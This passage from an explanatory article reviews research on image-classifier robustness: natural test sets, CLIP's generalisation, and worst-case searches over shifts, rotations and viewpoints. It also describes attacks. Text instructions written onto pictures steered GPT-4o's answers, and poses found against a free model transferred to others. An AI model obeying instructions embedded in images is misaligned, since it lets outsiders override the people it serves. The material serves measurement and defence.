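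Lens's advantage also disappeared in all the new set-ups. The real objects alone are weak evidence, since four objects under three lighting conditions give only 12 situations. Choosing the best of 288 camera settings for each model and situation would have raised accuracy on these objects to 97.9%. But that choice requires knowing the correct label in advance, and with 288 attempts some right answers will be luck, so a practical camera controller would probably gain less.

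## Tests on newly collected photographs

Researchers also test classifiers on ordinary, unaltered photographs. These contain real light, clutter and camera blur, in combinations that software and laboratory set-ups can only partly imitate. But the new photographs differ from the training set in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which nuisance caused an error.

The size of the drop in accuracy depends heavily on how researchers gather the photographs. Of three test sets from 2019, ImageNetV2 follows ImageNet's original collection process, ObjectNet contains images taken by people who were told how to place and photograph the objects, and ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a classifier had misclassified.

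### Repeating ImageNet's collection process

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's. Paid online workers checked the photographs under the original instructions, and the researchers then selected 10,000 of them. The new set should have been as easy as the old one, but every network lost accuracy, typically between 10 and 14 percentage points.

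| Network | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| VGG-19 (newer version) | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

Chance can't explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is only about one percentage point. The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the published scores weren't inflated by years of tuning to the same validation images, which should have made the newest networks lose the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

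The true drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 may be much smaller. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites a re-analysis that puts it below 3.6 points and attributes the rest to statistical bias in the replication. ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that classifiers are fragile. But it shows that a published accuracy depends on how strictly the test images were selected, so a buyer can get accuracy several points below the published figure even without fog or odd angles.

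### Photographs taken to instructions

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had 5,982 online workers photograph household objects in their own homes. Random instructions on each worker's phone specified one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. An outline on the screen showed how to line the object up. The researchers checked the 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000, which cover 313 kinds of object. Of these kinds, 113 are also ImageNet classes.

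On those 113 classes, six networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right. Seven people scored about 95% in a preliminary test, but they were asked to say which objects were present, not to choose from ImageNet's labels.

The six networks included VGG-19, which was also one of the four in the 2016 photograph test. Accuracy on ObjectNet was low, the drop was large, and people did far better, so ObjectNet gives the 2016 finding much stronger support than the original scores did.

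It is less clear how much each nuisance contributed. Barbu and colleagues report gaps between the best and worst conditions of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. But they ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if the condition makes no difference. A class has about 160 photographs, or 40 in each of the four rooms used as backgrounds. If a network were right 29% of the time in every room, chance alone would put about 15 points between the best and worst rooms. This chance gap is smaller for classes that are very easy or very hard, but much of the reported background effect could still be noise.

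The same objection applies to the researchers' claim that accuracy mostly recovers if one keeps only the best conditions. The rendered scenes, where one factor changed at a time, are better evidence that pose and background matter separately. ObjectNet's photographs also differ from ImageNet's in ways nobody controlled, such as how untidy the rooms were.

Barbu and colleagues also checked whether the networks just needed training on the new photographs. They retrained ResNet-152's last layer on 64 ObjectNet images per class, and accuracy rose from 29% to only 50%. Retraining the whole network might have helped more.

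All the objects in ObjectNet had to be safe and easy to move, so the dataset has no moving vehicles and no weather. Its results are evidence of a general weakness in classifiers, but they do not predict how accurate a classifier would be on images from a harbour camera.

### Photographs chosen because a classifier failed

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded many photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites and ran them through two ResNet-50 networks. They deleted any photograph that either network classified correctly in any of ten crops, or for which either network gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. From the rest, they picked clear pictures of a single object by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after these deletions and 80 reached the final set.

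ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs from 200 classes. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of them right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard images of these classes. People score an estimated 90% on ImageNet-A.

Many of the errors suggest that the networks rely on surroundings. They associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. A network classified different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

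The 2.2% figure does not predict performance in use, because the researchers discarded the photographs that the filtering classifier got right. Only 11% of the dragonfly photographs fooled it. Like the 2016 random walk, ImageNet-A is useful for finding errors but not for measuring how common they are.

Choosing images that one network misclassifies also distorts comparisons with other networks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori and colleagues, reports that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Fast progress on ImageNet-A is therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose its images. But the photographs are hard for other networks too. DeiT-base, a larger network of a different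 type, classified only 28.2% of them correctly.

### Effective robustness

A network that becomes better at recognising objects in general will usually do better on new photographs too. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues introduced a new measure:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy predicted from standard accuracy

The prediction comes from plotting both accuracies for many ordinary networks and fitting a line. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found that this rule fits well:

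predicted accuracy = 1.11 × standard accuracy − 20.2 points

Taori and colleagues fit their line on a stretched scale, but the simple rule above is close enough for an example. They imagine two models with the accuracies in the first two columns below. The predictions use the simple rule.

| Model | Standard images | Shifted images | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 points |
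| B | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 points |

Model A does better on shifted images than its standard accuracy predicts, while B does worse. B is still the better choice for a buyer because it is 10 points more accurate on standard images and slightly more accurate on shifted ones. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method helps with the shift itself.

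Effective robustness can mislead, because a method can raise it while making a network less accurate on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is how much a method changes accuracy on those images. In one test, they scored networks on the worst frame in a short stretch of video. Networks trained to resist computed pixel changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

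### From corruptions to natural photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, mainly to find out whether a network that copes well with digital corruptions also copes well with new photographs.

Effective robustness on corruptions was weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so one score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between robustness to computed pixel changes and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

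ImageNetV2 is not ideal for this comparison because it was never meant to include unusual fog or noise. Even the most robust networks were only about two points above the line, which leaves little variation to predict. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other natural test sets, and Hendrycks and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet-A. Training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks, which helps greatly with digital corruptions, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points.

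There are exceptions, such as ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions, on which combining two methods that digitally alter training images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore sometimes goes with better results on other datasets, but a buyer can't use it in place of a test on new photographs.

Larger and more varied training sets were the only remedy that helped on several natural test sets, but they helped unevenly. On ImageNetV2, some networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above the line, while another trained on 300 million images collected by Google was 0.2 points below it.

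### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line relationship also appears outside ImageNetV2. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained or collected more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted images. They stretched the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have less room to differ. On this scale, standard accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy across 219 ImageNet models. It explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on satellite pictures from later years, scored on the worst-performing region.

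Changing a model's size, its training time or how much data of the same kind it was trained on moved the model along the line but rarely off it. The deeper networks' higher scores in the 2016 photograph test fit this pattern.

On ObjectNet, the networks' accuracy also rose roughly in step with their ImageNet accuracy but remained some 40 points lower, so a linear relationship between the two doesn't mean that the loss is small.

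Some shifts don't produce a linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy after the shift. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The linear relationship also failed under some digital corruptions, such as Gaussian noise. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with nuisance features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better standard accuracy do worse after the shift.

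The most accurate model on a standard test may therefore not be the best at a new site. An operator can check whether the ranking holds there by testing several models on a modest number of local photographs.

### CLIP rises above the line

CLIP was the first model to depart clearly from the ImageNet line on many natural test sets at once. It learned from 400 million captioned images. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph with a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a truck", and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled training examples for the task.

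OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on natural shifts. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for a small version of CLIP. The table compares them with published scores for ResNet-152.

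| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 29% | 6.1% |
| Small CLIP model | 63.4% | 56.0% | 44.1% | 31.4% |

The CLIP model is 15 points less accurate than ResNet-152 on ImageNet but 15 points more accurate on ObjectNet. The rule above predicts 50.2% accuracy for CLIP on ImageNetV2, so CLIP's effective robustness there is about 6 points, although ResNet-152 still classifies more images correctly. The ImageNet-A comparison favours CLIP because the researchers chose photographs that a model closely related to ResNet-152 had misclassified.

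*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models were generally more robust than comparable standard networks only under natural shifts. Robustness to natural shifts therefore transfers to synthetic shifts no more reliably than robustness to synthetic shifts transfers to natural ones.

Much of the advantage also disappears when engineers adapt CLIP to a particular dataset. OpenAI trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, with a drop of 3.8 points on ObjectNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers robustness, though a significant part remains. A company that fine-tunes a web-scale model on its own tidy photographs could therefore raise the model's test score but make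 it perform worse in the field.

CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels, and OpenAI's researchers found almost no similar images in its training data. They conclude that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalisation itself and relies instead on training data so varied that almost nothing will be unfamiliar.

### Why CLIP did better

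*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) trained CLIP-style models on ImageNet photographs with their original captions and found them no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. CLIP's robustness advantage must therefore come largely from its web images rather than its captions. This could be because broad training data teaches a model features that work in new conditions, or because the web contains pictures much like those in the tests.

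Exact copies of test images in CLIP's training data explain very little of its accuracy. OpenAI searched for them and found a median overlap of 2.2% across 35 datasets, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. It found no overlap with ObjectNet, whose photographs are newer than the training data.

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for images that were similar to the test images rather than identical. They started with about 200 million web images plus ImageNet's training set, and removed every web image that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet training image was. Then they trained a CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

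| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.7% | 59.7% | 44.0% | 23.3% | 50.2% |
| Without 12.4 million similar images | 68.1% | 58.6% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 44.1% |

The model's accuracy hardly changed on photographs. On sketches it fell by 6 points, but it was still far above the roughly 14% that the researchers would expect of an ImageNet-trained network with similar standard accuracy. They concluded that close matches were not the main explanation.

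That experiment left many drawings in the training data. Even if no training sketch resembled a particular test sketch of a dog, a model could still learn how drawings represent objects from thousands of other sketches. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove all drawings. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a program to tell photographs from drawings and other depictions, and used it to extract 57 million photographs. They cleaned the test sets the same way.

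| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and other depictions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When drawings were left out of the training data, accuracy on drawings fell by more than half. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation. The evidence for this is strong for drawings, but the photograph-only model kept all of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, so drawings in the training data can't explain CLIP's success on unusual photographs.

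The experiments don't show whether that success depends on unusual photographs of other objects. Researchers could test this by removing every picture of an object on its side or at an odd angle from the training data and retraining the model. This would be harder than removing drawings, because no clear boundary separates usual from unusual photographs. The result for drawings suggests that accuracy might fall a good deal. A buyer with an uncommon kind of camera, such as a thermal one, has more reason to worry than one whose pictures resemble ordinary photographs.

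### Which gaps have closed

Recent web-scale models do much better on ObjectNet. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports zero-shot results for modified versions of MetaCLIP and SigLIP, two successors to CLIP. One MetaCLIP version scores 95.8% on ImageNet, 92.6% on ImageNetV2 and 91.0% on ObjectNet. One SigLIP version scores 96.7%, 94.0% and 87.8% on the same datasets.

These scores are too high to be ordinary accuracies. The same table gives a modified version of OpenAI's CLIP 94.6% on ImageNet, whereas OpenAI's best original model scored only about 76%. The table probably counts an answer as correct when the right label is among the model's five best guesses. By that measure, the best network that Recht and colleagues tested lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, and the two newer models lose about 3. On ObjectNet, the loss has shrunk from at least 40 points to between 5 and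 9. The gaps are probably larger for a single best guess, which is what matters for an automatic gate that acts on one label.

Label errors matter more as the gaps between test sets shrink. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that one model scored 77.0% on ImageNet's usual validation images and 87.1% on a set with cleaner labels. Some pictures have more than one reasonable label. For example, "space bar" and "computer keyboard" are separate ImageNet classes, but a photograph of one usually shows the other. Part of the 10-point difference may arise because the cleaner set leaves out ambiguous pictures that are also harder to classify. Still, the difference is large enough that a gap of 2 or 3 points between two test sets may reflect their labels rather than the models.

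Label errors don't fully account for the accuracy drop in the early ObjectNet results. Taori and colleagues note that Borji, a critic, found possible problems with the dataset's labels but still measured a substantial drop after allowing for them.

Some weaknesses have not shrunk with larger training sets. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests models on objects that appear without their usual neighbours. With a standard classifier on top, the gap between typical and unusual scenes was 19.3 points for the first DINO model, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3, which was trained on about 1.7 billion images. The three models differ in more than their training data, so the data may not be the cause. But the trend gives some reason to doubt that larger training sets will remove every dependence on context.

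### An audit of adversarially trained models

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on naturally difficult images. Six were "robust" versions of CLIP, which other researchers had trained further on images with computed pixel changes to make the models resist such changes.

The robust versions classified 34.2% of ImageNet-A images correctly, fewer than standard CLIP, although Jia and colleagues describe the two groups' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images as comparable. The robust versions also did worse on photographs of objects with misleading words attached. SigLIP 2 performed best overall. The researchers suggest that its more varied training data may be the reason, but they didn't test this.

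The 34.2% is a single figure for six models, so it doesn't show whether all of them became worse. But in an earlier test by Hendrycks and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained against computed pixel changes also did worse than the ordinary version, scoring 1.7% on ImageNet-A compared with 2.2%. Taori and colleagues' earlier correlation of −0.05 suggests that this kind of training brings no general benefit on new photographs.

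An engineer who hardens a classifier against computed pixel changes should therefore test it again on difficult but unaltered photographs, because the hardening could cause more errors when no one is attacking.

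## Nuisances chosen by an opponent

An opponent does not have to accept nuisances as they come. Someone who wants a classifier to fail can try several and use whichever works. Suppose a classifier mislabels a truck under 1% of random nuisances. An opponent who can test 100 independent ones finds at least one error with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With 10 tries the probability is about 10%, and with 300 it is about 95%.

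The risk depends on how the errors are spread over the trucks, as well as on the average error rate. If every truck has an independent 1% chance of being misclassified on each try, an opponent who makes 100 tries with one truck has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the classifier instead always fails on 1% of trucks and never on the others, its average error rate is still 1%, but the opponent succeeds only if the truck is among that 1%. Other ways of spreading the errors with the same average give the opponent a chance between 1% and 63%.

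### Three measures and their order

Wang and colleagues call worst-case robustness "adversarial robustness" (AR) and average robustness "probabilistic robustness" (PR). Their own measure, the lowest average over an allowed set of distributions, is "non-parametric probabilistic robustness" (NPPR). Averaged over many images, the three always come in the same order:

AR ≤ NPPR ≤ PR

The right-hand inequality holds because the set includes the distribution used for PR, so the lowest value over the set can't exceed PR. The left-hand inequality holds because an average is never below the smallest of the numbers being averaged.

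Which set of nuisance distributions to use depends on who controls the nuisances. If the nuisance is fog, the set could come from weather records at several harbours. If drivers might always park behind the same wall, the set has to include distributions that put all the probability on one nuisance, and NPPR then falls to AR.

The 2016 score averages confidence in the correct label, whereas PR counts correct answers. A classifier can only be wrong if its confidence in the correct label is at most 0.5, so the error rate is at most twice the difference between the 2016 score and 1. A score of 0.995 would guarantee an error rate of no more than 1%, but a 1% error rate could still give an opponent with 100 tries a 63% chance of finding at least one error.

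Wang and colleagues measured all three on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The nuisance was pixel noise that could change each colour value by up to 16 of its 255 steps. The table counts only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

| Network | PR, uniform noise | NPPR, estimated | AR, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.2% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
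| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 86.8% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 93.4% | 74.5% | 0.0% |

ResNet-18 looks best under uniform noise, but ResNet-50 beats it by more than 10 points under the least favourable distributions the researchers found. A buyer who expects unfamiliar noise might therefore choose the wrong network by relying on an ordinary average.

The NPPR figures are probably too high. They come from training a program to produce harmful noise, and such a search can miss the worst distribution. The ResNet-18 results suggest that it did. Noise that adapts to each image can do everything that fixed noise can, so it should lower accuracy at least as much, but it lowered accuracy only to 84.2%, while fixed noise lowered it to 73.3%.

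### Random noise and slightly directed noise

The gap between PR and AR has a geometric explanation. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, treat an image with *d* colour values as a point in *d*-dimensional space. Boundaries divide this space into regions, one for each label. The distance *r* from the image to the nearest boundary is the size of the smallest pixel change that alters the label.

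Random noise moves the point in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, almost every direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so the point has to travel much further to cross it:

random noise needed ≈ √d × r

Fawzi and colleagues also consider "semi-random" noise. Here chance supplies *m* patterns of pixel changes, and the opponent may mix them in any proportions. The required size falls to

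semi-random noise needed ≈ √(d/m) × r

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which gives these sizes:

| Patterns the opponent can mix | Noise needed, as a multiple of *r* |
|---|---|
| 1 (pure chance) | about 388 |
| 10 | about 123 |
| 1,505 (1% of all dimensions) | about 10 |
| 150,528 (full control) | 1 |

An opponent who can use ten patterns instead of one needs two thirds less noise. One who controls 1% of the dimensions needs only ten times the smallest possible change, which may still be too faint for people to see.

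The formulas hold with high probability if the boundaries near the image are almost flat, and become more exact as *m* grows. The researchers checked the second one on four networks, including VGG-19 from the 2016 photograph test. For values of *m* down to a hundredth of *d*, the noise needed averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. In a demonstration, they mixed faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" into a photograph. The result looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

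This theory explains why a classifier can tolerate sensor noise and still fail against an attacker with a little control over the pixels. It is less informative about natural nuisances. Tilting a truck by ten degrees changes many pixels by large amounts, although a single number describes the tilt. The image's high dimension doesn't protect the classifier against such changes, so researchers have to search over the tilt angles directly.

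### The smallest change that alters the label

In 2015, Fawzi and Frossard used Manitest to search for the smallest combination of shift, rotation and scaling that changes a classifier's answer.

To measure shifts and rotations on the same scale, Manitest adds up the small pixel changes along the whole path from one image to the other. Comparing only the first and last images would miss some of the movement, because once a small object has moved completely off its old position, moving it further doesn't change the pixel difference. Starting from the original image, Manitest searches outwards through a grid of transformations, always taking the nearest one next, and stops at the first that the classifier labels differently. The score is the length of the path to that transformation, relative to the overall intensity of the image, and a higher score means the classifier is more robust.

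On handwritten digits, a convolutional network and a classifier built from fixed filters had almost the same error rates, at 0.7% and 0.8%. The fixed-filter classifier was harder to fool with shifts, scoring 2.1 against the network's 1.7. On CIFAR-10 photographs with average or lower scores, the researchers could hardly see the change that fooled a three-layer network. The search grid was coarse, with rotations in steps of nine degrees, so even smaller changes may have worked.

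Each added parameter multiplies the number of grid points, which limits Manitest to about six parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) estimates the same kind of score for deep networks. Its algorithm finds a small transformation that fools the network, though not necessarily the smallest, and the estimate is based on that transformation.

### Shifts of a few pixels

Some changes are so small that an opponent doesn't need to search for them. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures by a single pixel. When they shrank each picture and placed it on a black background, the network's answer changed for up to about 30% of pictures. With ordinary crops, which are a better guide to normal use, the figure was between 5% and 14% for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, depending on the software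 version. Some of these changes must have been from one wrong label to another, or from wrong to right.

This happens partly because many of these networks save computation by keeping only every second position between layers. If a detector responds to a truck's wheel at one exact position, its response may be kept when the wheel falls on an even pixel and discarded when it falls on an odd one. In one of the networks, these steps together reduce the resolution by a factor of 60 in each direction, so the design guarantees the same output for only one shift in 3,600. Training on random crops helps, but according to Azulay and Weiss, mainly for pictures composed like those in the training set.

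Larger training sets have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) simulates a slight turn of the camera, which removes a strip of the scene from one side of the picture and adds a new strip on the other. The table shows how often the label stayed the same when the shift was random and when an opponent chose it.

| Model | Random, 1 pixel | Chosen, 1 pixel | Random, 9 pixels | Chosen, 9 pixels |
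|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |

Shifman and Weiss also report that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the best models' internal representation of about 40% of images. That figure comes from a much stricter test, which a model fails if the shift changes which of 1,300 images of the same class is the closest match, even when the label stays the same.

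*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) found similar behaviour in models that answer questions about pictures. It tested eight sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels on each of 560 pictures. A shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time, but at least one of the eight did so for 19% of the pictures. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the figures were 7% and 17%. If every picture had been equally vulnerable and the shifts had acted independently, eight tries would have changed GPT-4o's answer for about 49% of the pictures. The vulnerability is therefore concentrated in a minority of the pictures. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so newer ones may be steadier.

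### The worst rotation and shift

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared opponents of different strength on the same images. Each opponent could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to about a tenth of the image. The weakest picked one combination of rotation and shift at random, and a stronger one picked ten and kept the most harmful. The strongest tried all 775 combinations on a grid.

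| Accuracy | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet photographs (ResNet-50) | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Random changes lower the digit network's accuracy by only five points, so it would pass most tests based on them. But the full search finds changes that make it misclassify almost three quarters of the digits.

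These results also show that errors cluster in certain photographs. If every ImageNet photograph had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly after each random change, only about 1% would be classified correctly after all ten, but 47.8% were. Most photographs were misclassified under only a few transformations, while a sizeable minority were misclassified under at least a fifth of the grid.

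Lost content at the edges doesn't explain the failures. In a second version, the researchers added a black border so that nothing left the picture, and the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained on bordered images still fell from 73.6% to 15.4%. They didn't test people on the altered images, but a photograph tilted by 30 degrees is rarely hard to recognise.

Knowing the network's internals helped an opponent little. Following the network's gradients, the usual method for computing pixel changes, lowered ImageNet accuracy only to 63.1%, about as far as one random change did. The network's error rises and falls many times as a picture rotates, so a search that only moves toward higher error gets stuck on small peaks. Trying ten random changes worked much better and requires only the network's answers.

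Training a digit network to resist computed pixel changes did not help either. It scored 1.2% against the full grid, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. The weak results of hardened CLIP models on ImageNet-A are consistent with this. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* reports that such models did worse than plain CLIP in most of its tests, which also covered outlining objects and answering questions.

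### The worst viewpoint

Searching for the worst viewpoint requires a way to show the object from other sides. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that photograph collections such as ObjectNet contain unusual views but can't be used to find the worst one. Earlier searches used hand-made 3D models or many photographs of the same object.

The method in *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) needs only one photograph. It cuts out the object, reconstructs it in three dimensions, changes its rotation, position and size, and blends it back into the scene. An evolutionary search tries a batch of poses, keeps those that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label, and draws the next batch near them. A second program scores how natural each picture looks, which makes the search less likely to favor distorted images.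 The table gives accuracy on 300 ImageNet photographs.

| Model | Original photograph | Random pose | Worst pose found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, smallest version | 98.0% | 62.6% | 18.0% |
| OpenCLIP, largest version | 96.4% | 63.5% | 18.7% |
| BLIP-2, larger version | 81.0% | 55.7% | 15.7% |

Using a larger model is not a dependable defence. The largest OpenCLIP model has about 17 times as many weights as the smallest but was no harder to fool. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that larger models were more robust to its 100,000 worst-case views of computer-generated objects, but every model lost accuracy.

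Part of the loss in the table comes from the reconstruction software, which was used for the random and worst poses but not for the originals. To check this, Ruan and colleagues placed 12 real objects in the poses they had found and filmed them. OpenCLIP had recognised all the objects in their natural positions and none in the generated pictures. It was right 51.3% of the time on film, so the weakness is real but the generated pictures overstate it. The researchers report no result for the objects filmed in random poses, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining loss depended on searching for the worst ones.

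A worst-view test can also be unfair, because some views don't show what a classifier needs to identify the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined nine vision models and included "accidental" views, such as a painting seen from an angle that hides its structure. Ruan and colleagues limited the allowed poses to keep objects recognisable, and any worst-case score depends on such a limit.

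### Shadows, camouflage and decoys

People hid things from observers long before image classifiers existed. Shadows, camouflage and decoys can defeat a camera, but not all of them count as nuisances.

A shadow across a road sign doesn't change what the sign means, so it is a nuisance whether a tree or a person casts it. Camouflage is also a nuisance, as long as people can still find the camouflaged object.

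A decoy changes the object itself, so labeling an inflatable truck "truck" is a different kind of mistake from missing a real truck in fog. A guard looking at the same picture might well make the same mistake. Robustness to nuisances doesn't help here and may even hurt, because a classifier that ignores small irregularities could ignore the ones that reveal the decoy.

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested four models that control robot arms from camera images. In simulation, they turned the objects, moved a light around the scene, or laid an everyday image such as a barcode on the tabletop, where it covered nothing. They chose the image's position but not its content. The table gives the share of tasks that π0.5, the most reliable of the four when nothing was changed, failed to complete.

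| Change | None | Random | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object turned | 4% | 35% | 86% |
| Lighting | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| Picture on the table | 4% | 12% | 46% |

Random lighting made almost no difference, and even the worst lighting did limited harm. The position of a harmless picture mattered much more than a random test would suggest. The harmful settings also seem to be a small share of the possible ones. On one group of tasks, the worst rotations caused 98% of attempts to fail, but spreading the rotations ten times as widely reduced the failure rate to 18%.

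These failures to complete a task don't necessarily mean the system misrecognised an object, since a cup lying on its side may be harder to grip. All three changes also caused failures on a real robot arm.

### Whether real opponents search

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues objected that real opponents seldom optimise an image and instead use simpler means. A person who wants to get past a camera can cover it, wear a hood or wait for fog. If so, worst-case scores measure robustness to a rare kind of opponent, and engineers who work to improve them may neglect easier attacks.

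The objection is strong against calculated pixel changes, which require control over the image file or a carefully made object. It also applies to some searches over natural nuisances. Liu and colleagues' search allowed for 500 trial settings, and nobody can drive a truck up to a guarded gate 500 times without attracting attention. Suppose each approach has a 1% chance of fooling the camera, and each failure a 5% chance of getting the driver caught. A driver who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

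0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

Without the risk of being caught, success would only be a matter of time.

But ordinary nuisances are among the simpler means of attack. An opponent can park a vehicle at an angle without any mathematics, and Engstrom and colleagues needed only ten random tries to bring CIFAR-10 accuracy down to 20%. They conclude that worst-case robustness also matters outside strict security settings, because such changes are common and easy to find. Written words can be even simpler to use. Rosenfeld and colleagues placed short instructions in red text on their pictures, and for 92% of the pictures at least one instruction changed GPT-4o's answer. The design of the test partly explains that share, since a model that obeys both "yes" and "no" must change its answer at least once. The result still shows that an opponent may be able to steer some models without any search.

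Opponents can also develop an attack on one model and use it against another. Ruan and colleagues searched for harmful poses using one OpenCLIP model, then tested the pictures on SigLIP, which the search had not used. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 34.0%. In a similar test, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 75.4% to 50.3%, although random poses alone lowered it to 56.3%. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the instability of small, freely available models helps predict which questions larger commercial models get wrong. An opponent with a free model and a home computer can therefore fail hundreds of times in private and use only the most promising attempt against the target system.

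## Reports from deployed systems

A deployed classifier works alongside a particular camera, software that prepares the pictures, and people who act on its answers. Reports on five kinds of system describe poor performance under ordinary nuisances: face masks at border checks, bad lighting in eye clinics, glare and dust on roads, a change of viewpoint in a missile-recognition trial, and snow in a military targeting programme. The mask tests are the strongest evidence, because a public institute ran them on millions of photographs and later retested many of the same companies.

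### Face masks and the algorithms of early 2020

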